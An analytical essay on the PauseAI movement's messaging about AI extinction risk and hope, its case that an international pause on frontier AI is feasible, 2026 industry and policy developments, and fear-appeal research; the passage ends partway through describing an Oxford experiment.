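# How PauseAI combines warnings of extinction with the message that AI can still be stopped

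## What PauseAI tells people about danger, fear and action

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. An existential risk, which PauseAI often shortens to "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A March 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute inspired the movement's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI has since become a federation of national chapters. Maxime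 Fournes is chief executive of the coordinating body, PauseAI Global, and Meindertsma chairs its board.

In September 2025 PauseAI reworded its public statement, which asks governments to sign a treaty pausing the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The pause would last until people know how to build these systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" because some readers had taken it as a forecast that the wait would be short. In *Should we pause AI development* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Meindertsma told Spencer Greenberg that models already in use would stay legal, developers of smaller models could carry on, and only the largest training runs would stop. Work could resume once AI was "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour.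 When Greenberg pressed him, Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build such a system, or exactly how to define one, which leaves the length of the pause unspecified. He defended the proposal by arguing that society can reverse a pause but cannot reverse superhuman AI.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard. PauseAI lists it as a California nonprofit corporation registered on 24 January 2024. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal to funders by da Rui and Fournes, describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. The federation withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US the same year, in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The documents discussed below are the federation's, except where Elmore's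 name appears.

### Why warnings fail, in PauseAI's account

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is an unsigned web page about why people who hear that AI may kill everyone mostly do nothing. It sorts the obstacles into four groups: raising the subject, believing the warning, understanding the arguments behind it, and taking action.

People laugh when someone brings up the danger of AI, as they did on camera the first time the subject came up in the White House, and the next person with the same worry keeps quiet. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalls that admitting concern was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". Politicians also fear saying something wrong about a technical matter. Critics have called people who work on AI safety racists, cultists or part of a scheme by big technology companies to hype their products.

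The part on belief is by far the longest. It opens with normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a possible disaster and to expect life to go on as usual. PauseAI says about 80% of people show it during disasters. Its main example is the attack of 11 September 2001, when survivors in the towers waited six minutes on average before they left, and around a thousand people stopped to shut down their computers. That danger was already present in the building, whereas PauseAI later says that nobody will be able to see extinction before it is too late. A slow reaction to an alarm is therefore only a loose guide to how people treat a forecast.

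PauseAI next describes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a new idea clashes with what they already believe. A warning about extinction clashes with the beliefs that technology is easy to control, that clever people are in charge, and that one's children will grow old. Listeners can relieve the discomfort by finding some other reason for scientists' warnings, such as that the scientists take money from the industry, belong to a cult, or want attention. PauseAI also responds to these suspicions directly, arguing that many of the scientists have nothing to gain, that AI companies were almost silent about the risks until May 2023, and that the people who give the warnings share no leader, ritual or dogma.

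PauseAI describes denial as a coping mechanism that protects people from the pain of bad news, especially news of their own death. A related response is compartmentalisation, in which a person accepts the news but keeps it separate from the rest of their life. PauseAI applies the idea of denial to scientists too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that it is hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous, and that he probably did not want to think about it too much.

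Two other entries are instead arguments from a track record. One is that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. The other is that most new technologies have done more good than harm, and their opponents turned out to be wrong. A careful person could hold either view without being biased. PauseAI partly concedes this when it asks readers to understand the comparison with past doomsday predictions and not to be too hard on people who make it.

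PauseAI gives less space to why the danger is hard to understand. It says newcomers tend to underestimate the technical problem, proposing a stop button or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and that they expect a very intelligent machine to be kind. Specialists also write in jargon that PauseAI likens to a foreign language.

People who get past all this still have to act. PauseAI says that humans evolved to fear heights and large teeth, and that a superintelligent AI resembles neither. It also describes scope insensitivity, which means that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so they don't care ten times as much about a thousand deaths as about a hundred. To counter this, PauseAI argues that a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion). If the calculation doesn't move someone,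 PauseAI advises members to make the risk personal by talking about friends and family.

The author then describes feeling stressed and anxious while writing, partly from fear of the end and partly from the pressure to do something about it. Such stress "can be a good motivator, but it can also be paralyzing". The author adds that grasping the gravity of the matter can bring hopelessness and feel like a cancer diagnosis, because the problem seems too big for one person to tackle. The next heading is "But you can help!". Under it, PauseAI invites the reader to join the movement and says that writing a letter, protesting, donating or joining a community is not hard and has a real impact. This call to action takes five sentences, compared with several thousand words on obstacles, and gives no example of that impact.

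### The rules for speaking, and the reasoning under them

PauseAI has turned this diagnosis into instructions. One version of its *Theory of Change* lists six: defer to experts, use simple language, show emotions, emphasise uncertainty, make individuals feel responsible, and inspire hope. An earlier draft had only the first three, so PauseAI added responsibility and hope later, to a message that had started with worry and anger.

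PauseAI tells members to show their feelings, including anger, because doing so gives others permission to feel the same and because listeners are unlikely to take in news of possible extinction from someone who seems untroubled. In a 2026 post about PauseAI US, it set a limit on anger, rejecting attacks on people's character and a movement that runs on "personal drama and shaming". Several commenters objected that judging character is an ordinary part of ethics and that PauseAI was wrong to treat it as a breach of nonviolence.

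The rule on uncertainty forbids members to say that AI will take over, or to name the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) will arrive. A significant chance of disaster should be enough to make the case. PauseAI's newer playbook for spokespeople, from 2026, is a little at odds with this rule. It requires every representative to be able to explain, among other things, that "we may have less than a decade". A listener could easily remember the decade and forget the "may". PauseAI tells representatives to support the message with the AI companies' own forecasts, and to start with what people can already see, such as AI that writes emails, before moving on to what may follow.

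PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* also lists prohibitions, including "no tactical self-censorship". PauseAI writes that some organisations hide how worried they are, or ask for weaker policies than they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. If every group did this, it argues, nobody would be left to tell the truth. Meindertsma makes the argument at more length in a dialogue with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. They published it soon after the British AI summit of November 2023. Meindertsma says that toning things down is often reasonable for any one person, since extreme claims make the speaker look crazy, but that when all the lobbyists do it, politicians never hear what the lobbyists say in private. Ivanov admits to the temptation, and says that a person who fears superhuman AI within two years has every incentive to say it is ten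 years away.

The central reasoning is behind the rule about hope, which is meant to counter fatalism, the belief that nobody can stop AI development. People who hear about the danger feel dread, which keeps them from acting. Fatalism then makes them comfortable doing nothing, because nobody is obliged to work for a lost cause. On this view, a warning alone can help the movement no more than silence would, so the speaker must also offer a remedy that could work and something for the listener to do.

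The speaker is trying to supply what persuasion researchers call efficacy, the belief that a remedy works (response efficacy) and that one can help bring it about, alone (self-efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy). PauseAI addresses all three in plainer words. It points to the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, tells people that a letter is easy to write, and offers them a community. Its demand that individuals feel responsible counters a different excuse, the hope that someone competent is already handling the problem. Members are to say, "There are no adults in the room right now". PauseAI's growth strategy applies the same thinking to recruitment, so "But you can help!" serves to recruit people as well as console them. PauseAI makes big requests of newcomers on the theory that people who feel in control are more likely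 to act, and it designs every page of its website to steer visitors towards joining.

da Rui and Fournes give a second reason to fight fatalism, and it does not depend on anyone's feelings. If enough people believe that the race to build superintelligence cannot end, nobody tries to end it, and the belief comes true. A cheerful fatalist does as much damage here as a despairing one. Whether a pause is in fact within reach is another matter, which takes more than psychology to settle.

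Meindertsma goes further than either document. In both conversations he suggests that a remedy helps people to *believe* the warning. He pictures the mind as a web of ideas in which a new idea takes hold only if it fits, and one that demands action fits badly when a person sees no possible action. Greenberg compared this to people learning that their clothes come from exploited child labour. They may deny or rationalise it, but some will switch shops because they can. With AI, most people have no idea what the equivalent would be. Meindertsma agreed, and told Clearer Thinking that people are "maybe" more likely to accept dark news if they also hear what they can do about it. This was a hunch from many conversations. If it is right, it describes how people come to accept a claim, but the existence of a remedy is no evidence that the danger is real.

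Dread does not always lead to inaction. After attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and on his home, PauseAI published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which condemned the violence and said that some frightened people feel deeply disempowered and have lost faith in democracy. It presented PauseAI's "vision of hope", a pause won by democratic means, as the alternative to that desperation. PauseAI therefore now also uses hope to keep frightened people peaceful, a purpose that the original rule about dread and inaction did not cover. PauseAI also declared that its members are "not so-called doomers", since they believe a pause is entirely achievable. Some two years earlier, the introduction to the dialogue with Ivanov had called both participants "AI doomers".

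### Where the documents pull against each other

On its psychology page, PauseAI complains that films and novels have conditioned people to expect a happy ending. Viewers assume the hero will outwit the machine, it says, whereas the realistic scenarios have no hero and end badly. Yet members are supposed to inspire hope and tell each listener "You need to be the one to do this", which casts the listener as a hero. The two messages are mostly compatible, because PauseAI's hope is that people will act before a superintelligence is built, not that someone will defeat it afterwards. That hope also depends on effort, while a filmgoer expects a happy ending without doing anything. But this condition is easily lost in a short message. In a comment under *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a reader who had written notes on the dialogue for Meindertsma worried that the most effective ways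 of talking about solutions rely on a trick, saying "we can solve this" when the honest version is "we might improve odds slightly". Exaggerating the odds in this way would fit poorly with PauseAI's rule against tactical self-censorship about danger.

The account of denial is harder to defend. If disbelief is a defence against pain, then disagreement becomes a symptom, and firmer disagreement looks like deeper denial. PauseAI comes close to saying this about AI researchers. It counts them among the "most fierce AI risk deniers" and attributes their resistance to the difficulty of admitting that their work is dangerous. Elsewhere it tells members to defer to experts, so it treats experts as authorities if they warn of the danger and explains their views psychologically if they don't. It partly addresses this by asking for empathy, saying that people in denial "are not stupid" and are reacting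 naturally to bad news. That makes conversations kinder but still treats disagreement as denial. The movement does better when it argues, and an index of PauseAI's web pages includes one on counterarguments and another that rebuts sceptics. The dialogue opens with a fair warning that two sceptics discussing the delusions of doomers would probably find plenty of material. The commenter suggested telling people "I had cope too" instead of "you have cope now".

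Accepting responsibility can also weigh heavily on a person, as it has on Meindertsma. He thought about AI safety for some seven years as an interesting abstraction. It frightened him only after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, when he made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life. For about two months he cried every few days, and he compares the experience to grief after the diagnosis of a fatal disease. He told Ivanov that he is now driven by a sense of responsibility so strong that a clumsy email to a politician feels like putting lives at risk. He does not enjoy it, and says he has to "stick my head in the sand" every so often to function. The movement's founder took on the responsibility that its strategy prescribes, and he copes partly through the avoidance that its psychology page warns against. One man's account proves little about members in general, but it fits the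 page's remark that the pressure to act can paralyse. Somebody who feels a literal duty to save everyone will also never have done enough, because manageable tasks such as writing a letter cannot fulfil that duty.

PauseAI has written little for people in that position. The same index has about a hundred entries, including guides to flyers, press releases, lobbying and local groups, but only the psychology page covers living with fear or anxiety. That page treats coping mostly as an obstacle to belief and action, and its only advice to readers who feel hopeless is to take part. Fournes gives similar advice in a forum comment. After wishing the reader well, Fournes recalls taking more than thirty years to get past cynicism and see that individuals can change history, then invites the reader to "speed-run this process" and join.

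In a personal post, *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, Elmore (2024) of PauseAI US argues that people in the field have let their estimates of the stakes inflate unchecked. She writes that anyone who thinks about AI capabilities every day easily grows more scared and more convinced that doom is near and almost certain, and that she has felt this pull herself. She thinks such certainty is unnecessary, because a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe would be more than enough reason to try for a pause. Meindertsma reasons similarly when he calls even a 1% chance of being wrong too high. But he also holds that people must take in the danger emotionally before they will act on it, and he told Ivanov that anxiety is the appropriate response to the present situation. By Elmore's threshold, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely and doesn't feel anxious about it already has sufficient reason to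 join.

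## The argument that a pause can be achieved

PauseAI responds most fully to people who think a pause is impossible in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, a web page from about 2024. It argues that the public already wants a pause, that governments could enforce one through the few companies that make AI chips, and that countries have agreed to ban dangerous technologies before. It also argues that the industry is in a weak position to resist and that pessimism is one of the obstacles.

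### What the polls asked

PauseAI writes that almost 70% of the public supports a pause on AI development. The figure matches two American surveys. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 41% strongly supported it and 28% somewhat. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* also lists a survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, in which 69.1% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development.

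PauseAI's other figure, more than 60% support for an international treaty to ban AGI, is harder to trace. Its list of polls includes two likely sources. In a British YouGov poll, over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence globally. In the Sentience Institute's American survey, 62.9% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, with no mention of a treaty. PauseAI seems to have combined the treaty in the first poll with the AGI ban in the second.

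PauseAI wants a worldwide halt with no end date, while polls have found support for more limited pauses. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on some 28 surveys, concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. A newer poll, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, comes closer to PauseAI's demand. In the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 US adults favoured pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed this. New regulations are a much easier condition to meet than PauseAI's, which is knowing how to build such systems safely. The polls support PauseAI's point that the public doesn't find a pause "radical", although few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

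### Enforcing a pause through chips

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and PauseAI argues that governments could track these as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. It names three monopolies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan alone manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia alone designs the most advanced graphics processors. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says that if any one of these companies paused, the entire AI industry would pause.

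That claim is too strong. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and AI companies could keep training on the chips they own. The end of sales would limit growth for years before it stopped anyone. Nvidia is also easier to replace than the other two, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, though TSMC makes those too. In China, Huawei designs AI chips that a Chinese manufacturer produces.

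The concentration of the chip industry makes a treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors would have few factories and large data centres to watch, but it gives the companies no reason to stop. PauseAI proposes to lobby them and the governments with leverage over them, which means asking Nvidia to give up its main source of income or asking a government to force it to. Control over chips would also weaken over time, as better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer of them.

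### Three earlier agreements

PauseAI lists eight agreements and institutions as evidence that a treaty is possible, including the Outer Space Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a list can show that countries sometimes give up a technology, but not how often, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. PauseAI's answer to anyone who thinks AI resembles the failures is that everything that ever happened had a first time. This is true, but it could be said in favor of any proposal.

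The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case. PauseAI credits it with cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99% since 1986. Like frontier AI, the chemicals came from a few large companies and threatened people far from where they were made. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a pause treaty could do the same with chips. But scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer by 1985, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast. Governments first promised only to halve production of the chemicals, and did not agree to end it until 1990. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes it could sell. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would earn its developers as much money or give a country the same military advantage.

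The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to AI on the military side. It deals with knowledge that also has peaceful uses, and a state that cheats might gain an advantage over its rivals. It has no inspectors with the power to check that members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. A ban on frontier AI that relied on trust would invite the same cheating, and the cheater would stand to gain more. Large training runs may be easier to detect than a germ laboratory, though, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Da Rui and Fournes account for the convention's weakness by asking for verification and a standing body to enforce the treaty.

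Human cloning interests PauseAI because it seems to show that a treaty may not be needed. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration is not binding, but PauseAI says that some 60 countries have banned cloning fully or partially and that there has been no verified case of a cloned human. Cloning is also the only one of the three cases in which governments acted before anyone had made what they feared, as PauseAI wants them to do with superintelligence. But very few people wanted to clone a human, and no company or army stood to gain much from it, so the bans may have prevented little. Da Rui and Fournes make much the same distinction, writing that countries reached the cloning moratorium without a strong political constituency behind it, but that AI needs one because the incentives to continue developing it are so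 much stronger.

### Who has to pause

PauseAI's texts disagree about which countries must take part. PauseAI's *The feasibility of a Pause*, an earlier draft of the feasibility page, treats a ban "just in the US" as the urgent step. The later version adds that a ban in California alone might be enough, since China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind" and could join a treaty afterwards. The *Theory of Change* tells readers not to expect a local pause, because of the race between companies and between countries. Da Rui and Fournes ask for a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". Their table of ways the movement could fail includes being seen as wanting the West to pause while China wins. It lists opponents quoting PauseAI's own materials to that effect as a warning sign, and the feasibility page could easily be quoted that way.

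"Pretty far behind" is also out of date. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer than any of these figures.

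If the United States had a full year's lead and paused alone, Chinese developers who kept their pace would catch up after a year and could then move ahead. They might well slow down without a leader to follow, but a pause that is supposed to last until superintelligence is safe can't depend on that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a better argument for an American pause. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks many years of slowdown are needed and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He argues that the United States should pause anyway to buy time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate hard for a treaty, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China is determined to race.

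### How strong is the opposition?

PauseAI writes that few companies are able to lobby against the movement and that a pause would threaten few workers' jobs. Few companies do train frontier models, and PauseAI would leave existing products alone. But a few rich companies can organise more easily than a scattered public, as Fournes argues in the comments under the 2026 appeal to funders.

These companies have a lot to lose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The number of groups lobbying the US federal government on AI had already grown from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to Time.

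The pressure has also worked. A draft US order of May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the consultant Craig McDonogh says President Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, including from his former adviser David Sacks. The version he signed gives the government 30 days. If companies can shorten a review by two thirds, an indefinite halt will meet far stronger resistance than the feasibility page allows for. Da Rui and Fournes have in effect dropped the claim, since they say the industry's lobby already has significant influence on policymakers.

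### Fatalism and the case for trying

PauseAI's argument that fatalism is self-fulfilling holds up better. A pause needs people to campaign for it, draft it and vote for it, and few will do so if they are sure it will fail. But even if hope is necessary for a pause, it may not be sufficient.

Whether convincing AI companies that a pause is possible helps bring one about depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies would both rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Each keeps going because it expects the other to, and both would stop if they came to expect a pause. But if each would secretly carry on after the other stopped, because it thinks winning is worth the risk, then confidence in the other side makes cheating more attractive, and only inspection and penalties help. Da Rui and Fournes describe both kinds of actor. In their account, some company leaders and politicians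 are stuck in a race they think inevitable, and the movement must show them a way out. The argument against fatalism can work on this group. Others are reckless, and a treaty must bind them.

The feasibility page ends with a section called "Decision theory says: try it anyways". In it, PauseAI recommends that people join even if they think a pause is quite improbable, unless they have a better strategy or don't believe in the biggest risks. The section gives no calculation, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

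Suppose a pause is worth 10,000 units and a campaign raises the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units. The campaign uses 1 unit of time and money. There is also a 0.05% chance that it backfires and does as much harm as a pause would do good, an expected loss of 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 units. The expected net gain is therefore 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 units.

| Invented case | Expected gain | Cost | Expected loss from backfire | Result |
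|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Backfire twice as likely (0.1%) | 10 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Backfire at 0.1%, but a tenth as harmful | 10 | 1 | 1 | +8 |
| Campaign raises the chance of a pause by only 0.01 points | 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

With the starting stakes, the conclusion reverses if the chance of backfire exceeds 0.09%. It also reverses if the same effort would produce more than 4 units elsewhere, a case PauseAI allows for by making an exception for people with a better strategy. If the stakes are large enough to make a tiny chance of success worth pursuing, a tiny chance of serious harm matters just as much, but PauseAI counts only the chance of success. It also leaves out of this last step some benefits it claims elsewhere, such as making milder safety laws look reasonable by comparison.

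A commenter under the 2026 appeal passed on the concern that a mass movement could backfire, either because companies could co-opt it and use the resulting rules to entrench themselves or because it could leave China in sole control of the research. Another commenter replied that this sounded like a reason to lie down and accept extinction. A third pointed out that co-option is bad only if the outcome is worse than unregulated competition, which the critics had not shown. The reply on PauseAI's behalf was more cautious than either, accepting that good intentions don't make action better than inaction and that PauseAI has a burden of proof. PauseAI hopes to meet that burden with a single demand that is hard to distort and a structure that resists capture.

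### Five conditions, and the events of 2026

da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires five things:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

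Before an eventful autumn, they wrote that PauseAI can work on the public mandate, the will of governments and the response to events. They left most of the rest to experts and policy organisations.

The largest change has been among elites. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026). Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Public agreement among four rivals that AI is moving too fast gives PauseAI much better evidence than anything it could cite in 2024.

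They did not agree to pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 km/h after reading the new essay.

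The most concrete step was Anthropic's delay to its next model, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. The company put off the main training run by at least six weeks. Research continues in the meantime, so Lifland's modelling gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A second measure would do more. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it to improve later ones. If the company kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Anthropic has shown that a company can choose to delay a training run, but a pause would have to stop more than training runs.

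There are also signs of a public mandate. Berkowitz describes members of Congress begging the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session to act on AI before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a forced pause. Politicians evidently thought that being tough on AI would win votes. But most measures that would satisfy such voters fall well short of a halt.

Political will in the major powers is the condition furthest from being met. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traces how the US government has become more cautious since 2025, when its official plan described a race for "global dominance". But when Trump brought the AI chiefs to the White House on 29 September, they signed a one-page voluntary accord, which Basu sums up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres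 there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Berkowitz found nobody in China becoming more cautious in the same way. Da Rui and Fournes reply that the race is partly a story the two countries tell about each other. They note that China added loss of control to the risks in its official AI safety framework in 2025, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings of catastrophe, though they also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

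Two agreements reached during the year contain measures that a treaty might use. According to Basu, the White House accord asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration promoted by the French president. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that it promises shutdown mechanisms and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. In the text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Auditors and shutdown mechanisms would be useful to a pause, but nobody has yet built an international system that could verify one.

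September also brought the kind of sudden opening that PauseAI had said it must be ready for. The White House accord came only 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the companies took part in shaping the response. PauseAI had built a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model earlier in the year. A commenter under the appeal questioned whether a movement is needed at such moments, pointing to a US ban on another Anthropic model, Fable, that came without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but answered that a later president can undo whatever a president does overnight.

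### The countries that matter most

A blunter objection in the same comments is that American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese companies develop frontier AI, but the PauseAI federation operates in neither country. PauseAI US works in America but is a separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that they have no organised presence in Asia and say they want to build one.

Members replied that every country has some influence on the others. One from Australia noted that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. Another suggested that neutral states such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as a surrender. The critic guessed that a treaty is about three times likelier to succeed if it starts with American policymakers than with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number.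 The Paris Call is a small test of what other countries can do. France brought governments and companies together, but the United States and China did not sign.

The Australian member's initial gut feeling was that a pause treaty had about a 15% chance of happening. Recent events had raised that estimate, though to "nowhere near 50%". Someone who accepts the estimate still needs to know how much of that chance depends on what PauseAI does before deciding whether to join.

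## Experiments and surveys on fear and hope

PauseAI's rule that a warning needs a remedy closely resembles a theory from health communication. Health campaigns often use fear appeals, which try to persuade by describing a threat, such as the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals change some people's behaviour and merely upset others. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, Witte drew on several earlier theories and brought the emotion of fear back into them.

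In Witte's model, people first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. They lose interest if it seems trivial or remote, but if it seems serious and close, they become afraid and go on to judge the remedy. People who believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Those who don't try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or turning against whoever raised it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, treats these as two separate processes, danger control and fear control. PauseAI's account of dread, denial and inaction matches fear control almost exactly.

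Research on fear appeals fits PauseAI's remedy less well than its warning. A smoker who quits is safer whatever other smokers do, but someone who writes to a politician about AI is safer only if many other people also act and governments then agree to a treaty. Witte's model can cover this case if efficacy includes the belief that a group can succeed, but most fear-appeal studies are about people protecting their own health.

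### What a remedy adds to a warning

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score. The more frightening messages moved people towards the recommended position by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so the average person who saw them was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

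Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when the message included a statement of efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These findings support PauseAI's advice to offer a remedy, but not its reason for the advice, which is that dread keeps people from acting. If dread simply did that, a warning on its own would do no good or would backfire.

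The difference between 0.43 and 0.21 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it mostly compares different studies, which may differ in other ways. Some experiments varied efficacy directly, with conflicting results. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, a stronger threat had no effect with a weak efficacy message (−0.01) and a large effect with a strong one (0.81). In Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, the threat worked about as well with no efficacy message (1.42) as with a full one (1.22). The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the whole analysis with a 2013 review of only six studies, in which threat had a limited effect, and only when people felt able to change.

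In other results, messages that stressed only a threat's severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed the listener's own exposure did change behaviour. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be, so a warning about it is more likely to lack a sense of personal exposure, which PauseAI's advice to make the risk personal addresses. Fear appeals also worked better for actions people take once (0.43) than for those they must repeat (0.21), which suggests that a frightening speech will produce signatures more readily than regular volunteers. In the 21 samples that allowed a test, highly frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones.

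About four fifths of the samples concerned health, and few people have experience responding to warnings of human extinction. The 13 samples on the environment or society gave an average of 0.24, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.45. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in it the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 analysis, recommended against using fear alone and said in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts. PauseAI's guides to lobbying and running a local group are closer to such training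 than "But you can help!" is.

Research on climate politics gives some reason to think that efficacy matters for collective problems too. In *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, Hart and Feldman (2016) separated the belief that one can take part in politics from the belief that the proposed action would reduce the problem. They tested statements that encouraged or discouraged each belief. According to *What motivates people to defend science*, both beliefs led to stronger intentions to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies. PauseAI asks people to do these things, although intending to attend a rally takes much less effort than attending one.

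### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

The closest test of PauseAI's approach is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger repeated questions from 2023 polls, so she ran the study that year or soon after. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article on AI risk, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either in the hands of bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

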